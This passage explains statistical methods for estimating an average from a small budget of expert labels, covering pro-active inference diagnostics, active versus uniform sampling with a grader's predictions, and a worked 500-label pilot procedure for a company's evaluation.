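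A direct test supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues froze the initial model in pro-active inference and left the competing methods unchanged. Pro-active inference then no longer beat uniform sampling with predictions on the three datasets where updates had helped, and it went from losing to winning on the three where updates had hurt. Freezing also reversed most of the comparisons with prediction-powered active testing, although on the malware data it only narrowed the gap.

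This shows that updating can determine which method does better, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of choosing items. The uniform method in this test kept updating its own predictions, even on the datasets where updates made them worse. Freezing both models would show whether choosing items helps when the predictions are equally good.

The third diagnostic, the **initial variance ratio**, divides the variance of the random-sampling estimate by the variance that pro-active inference would have if it never updated its first predictions and sampling probabilities. A ratio above 1 favours pro-active inference. The ratio ranked the seven datasets in nearly the same order as the actual gains over random sampling, even though it does not account for updates.

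With the best sampling rule, the company's ratio is 4.2. If its scores were backwards, the ratio would be 0.85. Using a plain average as the baseline lowers these figures to 3.4 and 0.68.

### Deciding from a pilot sample

All three diagnostics used every label in the pool, so they explain results after the fact. Wu and colleagues suggest that a small pilot sample could approximate them beforehand, but leave the development and testing of this idea to future work. For an average, the variance formula already provides a simple version. When the pool is much larger than the labelling budget, the variance of each estimate is roughly K/n_b, where K is

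- Var(Y) for a plain average,
- the average of (Y − f(X))² for uniform sampling with predictions,
- the average of (Y − f(X))² · (n_b/n)/π(X) for active sampling.

The company knows π(X) for every answer before any expert sees it, so one random pilot can estimate all three. In the active version, a squared residual gets less weight the more likely the sampling rule is to select that kind of answer. The table shows the values that a very large pilot would give.

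| Estimate | K |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.160 |
| Uniform, with predictions | 0.080 |
| Active, correct scores | 0.051 |
| Active, reversed scores | 0.231 |
| Active, reversed scores, half uniform | 0.114 |

If the scores were reversed, the company would learn from the pilot to keep the grader's predictions but ignore its uncertainty. A practical procedure with 500 labels could run as follows.

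1. Fix the grader and one or two candidate sampling rules, and calculate every answer's labelling probability under each.
2. Send 100 answers to the experts, chosen uniformly at random, and estimate K for each option.
3. Use a plain average if its K is the smallest. Otherwise use the predictions, and sample unequally only if the active K is clearly below the uniform one. Even then, keep some uniform sampling in the mix.
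4. Retrain the model on half of the pilot and check its squared error on the other half. If the error doesn't fall, leave the model frozen.
5. If most residuals have the same sign, use a design with a fixed number of labels.
6. Spend the other 400 labels on the whole pool under the chosen rule. Average the pilot estimate and the new one with weights of one fifth and four fifths, set in advance.

The second part is unbiased whatever the pilot found, so the final estimate is unbiased as long as the pilot estimate keeps the original predictions. The pilot reduces precision only slightly if the scores are correct. The standard error would be about 1.12 points with the pilot, compared with 1.05 for 500 well-chosen labels and 1.30 for uniform sampling with predictions.

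A pilot of 100 is still imprecise because it would contain only about eight missed faults. That is enough to rank active sampling above uniform sampling in about 19 out of 20 pilots, but not enough to compare a dozen similar rules. In the power analysis by Chen and colleagues, studies planned from their pilots reached at least the intended 80% power in checks on separate data. This is only limited reassurance for a pilot of 100, because those pilots held 727 cells, 748 people and 5,090 images, more than the number of labels each study then needed with predictions.

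Rare faults are the hardest case. If the grader confidently passes 15 dangerous answers in the pool of 10,000, a random pilot of 100 has an 86% chance of containing none. When a pilot has no residuals, K is zero for every method that uses predictions. The company should then collect more random labels before it trusts the grader's scores.
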